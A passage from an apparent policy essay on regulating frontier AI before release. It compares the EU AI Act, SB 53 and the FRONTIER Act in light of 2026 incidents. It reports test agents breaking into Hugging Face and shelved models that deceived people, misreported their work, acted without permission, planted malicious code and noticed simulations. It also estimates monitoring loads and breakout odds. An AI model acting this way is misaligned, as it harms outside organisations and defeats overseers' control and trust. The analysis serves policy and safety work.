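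The break-in at Hugging Face was worse. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the agents were running with reduced safeguards so that the company could measure their full cyber abilities. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. The test itself can be dangerous, which is a difficult problem for any rule that requires testing before release. A law that made developers test for cyber abilities without requiring secure test environments could cause some of the accidents it was meant to prevent.

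Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that after a research model gained limited internet access, the company again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October.

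eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that models from Anthropic and Meta also gained access to real organisations during evaluations. It says OpenAI's extra monitoring requires about 20% more computing during development. The extra computing rises with the amount of research rather than the number of customers.

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. The model had fallen short on alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, says that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside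 tools when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that development had to be safe inside the company as well as after release (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

A model still exists in the laboratory after its release is shelved. Jackson (2026) notes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI will build later versions on the same base model. Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it, because any company loses money by holding back its best product and its rivals may be less careful.

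Britain's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, Jackson reports. It invented identities to deceive software developers and put malicious code into open-source projects. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret. But Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment testing, pointed out that it also attacked targets it had described as real.

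### What the law asks of a model with no customers

The AI Act, California's SB 53 and the proposed FRONTIER Act treat the period before release quite differently.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53, as enacted | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release duties begin | When the developer first supplies the model on the EU market | When an outsider gets access for use | When an outsider gets access for use |
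| Internal use | Disputed | Large developers must plan for its risks and send the state a summary, normally every three months | The same duties, owed to the Commerce Department, plus outside assessment of very large developers |
| Theft of weights | Developers must secure models with systemic risk | Reportable if it leads to death or injury | Reportable in itself |

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models depend on "placing on the market", which means supplying a model in the EU for the first time in the course of business, whether or not anyone pays. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before that point. Under Recital 97, a developer's own model should also be exempt when the developer uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

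Both conditions are open to dispute. Suppose a laboratory uses an unreleased model to write most of the code for its chatbot and to produce training data for the next version. The laboratory could say that the model wasn't essential because its engineers could have done this work themselves. A regulator could reply that the chatbot would not exist in its present form without the model. If the model then escaped and read strangers' medical records, it would be hard to argue that nobody's rights were affected, but the duty to prevent the accident would then apply only after it had happened.

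The argument that the Act covers internal use is stronger when the developer already sells a related model. The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess risks from development as well as use. If GPT-6 Astra and the shelved GPT-6.1 came from the same pre-training run, the European Commission could treat GPT-6.1 as part of a model already on the market. The argument is much weaker for a laboratory that has never released anything. The EU's investigation of the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents may settle some of these questions.

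SB 53 explicitly covers internal use, requiring a large developer's published plan to explain how it manages catastrophic risks from using its own models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. But the plan can be vague. Bullock says that Elon Musk's company xAI complies with a document that describes its practices only in general terms, and that California has no realistic way to demand more. The law also defines reportable incidents narrowly. Theft of weights or loss of control counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury, which is consistent with the state's position that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in.

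The FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement for both. In the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, but the bill's definition of catastrophic risk also covers developing, storing and using one. A large developer would have to review its risk assessments before deciding to use a model internally, as well as before releasing it. The outside assessors of very large developers would also have to examine internal use.

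Giving even one outside customer access to a model counts as deployment, so in Case A the first of the 2,000 vetted users would trigger the public report on the model. The bill exempts access given to outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate a model. This sensibly protects outside safety testing, but a company could describe a preview for 50,000 customers as an evaluation, and someone would have to decide whether that was its main purpose.

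The bill has two other gaps. Its internal-use duties apply only to developers that meet its financial tests, so a rich laboratory that used its models only internally and had no sales would not have to submit the quarterly summary. The cryptographic discoveries also don't fit the definition of a critical safety incident, because authorised researchers found them during tests and nobody lost control of a model. A developer might mention such a discovery in its next summary, but the 72-hour deadline would not apply. Anthropic and OpenAI say they reported theirs promptly. Jackson criticises OpenAI's record on disclosure because the company apparently took weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data.

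Outsiders can learn little about these dangers unless the developer or its staff tell them. Bullock therefore objects that the June federal draft, from which the bill grew, would have protected only whistleblowers who reported a breach of federal law. A company can run a dangerous experiment without breaking any law, and the draft would not have protected an employee who warned the government about it.

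### Where scale still matters

Scale still affects these dangers. More accounts give attackers more ways in, though determined attackers will find a way into a small service too. More accounts also make monitoring a much larger job. Suppose each customer starts 20 sessions a day and an automated monitor flags one session in 10,000. With 2,000 customers, the company gets four alarms a day. If each takes ten minutes to check, one employee could check them all in 40 minutes. With 60 million customers, the company gets 120,000 alarms a day and needs 2,500 people to check them.

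The cost per customer is the same, so a successful company could probably afford those people. Linking the alarms is harder, because an attacker can divide a job among several accounts so that each part looks harmless. The whole job is easier to recognise among 2,000 known customers than among 60 million strangers.

Scale also matters inside the laboratory, where the relevant measure is how many models run at once and how long they run unsupervised. If an agent broke out on average once every 100,000 hours (an invented rate), a single agent would have about a 0.02% chance of breaking out in a day. With the 1,200 agents that OpenAI assigned to its security tests, there would be a 25% chance that at least one broke out that day. Neither case would involve any users. This simple calculation also ignores that real agents can help one another, as OpenAI's did.

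Release can make a fault found inside the laboratory far more damaging. OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. If the model had done something harmful without permission in one task in a million, this would have happened about once every 100 days in internal use, at 10,000 tasks a day, and about 100 times a day after release, at 100 million tasks a day.

OpenAI argues for releasing models in stages because, it says, no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. It wants to start with limited, monitored access and widen it as it fixes problems. The July case supports this approach, because limited access kept the problem small and let the company pause the model. But a staged release works best for faults that cause modest harm the first time. If a fault were catastrophic and too rare to show up in limited use, waiting for it to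 occur would be a terrible way to find it at any stage.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* therefore argues for acting even earlier, by requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The eventual goal is a "safety case", an evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power, although OpenAI admits that making one as rigorous for AI will be difficult.

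### Does the danger have to wait for adoption?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in capabilities. They expect AI to be transformative, but think institutions will take time to absorb it. Two of them made a similar case in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compared AI with electricity and the internet.

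If they are right, triggers based on deployment look better than the events of 2026 suggest. Employers can't replace their staff with a model overnight, and schools and hospitals buy new systems slowly. A regulator who watches adoption would see many effects coming in time to respond.

But a single severe event can happen before AI is widely adopted. A hospital may take five years to adopt AI, and an attacker can use AI against it in the meantime. The argument about bottlenecks concerns how fast society as a whole will change, so it tells us little about the worst thing one person or one escaped model could do this year. Bottlenecks do slow some attackers, such as those who need to do difficult laboratory work in biology, but they slow a hacker who already has the right tools much less.

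Organisations that are slow to replace their encryption can increase the danger. Anthropic and OpenAI are hurrying to move their systems to post-quantum encryption and expect to finish in the first half of 2027. Banks, hospitals and small governments have less expertise and will probably take longer. Until they finish, they may remain exposed to weaknesses that a model with no customers could find in a laboratory.

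Kapoor and colleagues partly answer this by also calling for much more work on resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI risks. For cybersecurity, OpenAI similarly wants governments to require developers, hosts, companies that offer AI products, and users to secure the systems they control, and to help modernise cyber defences. Better defences would help whether an attack came from a customer, a stolen copy or a test that went wrong. But they will take years to build, and the most capable models already exist.
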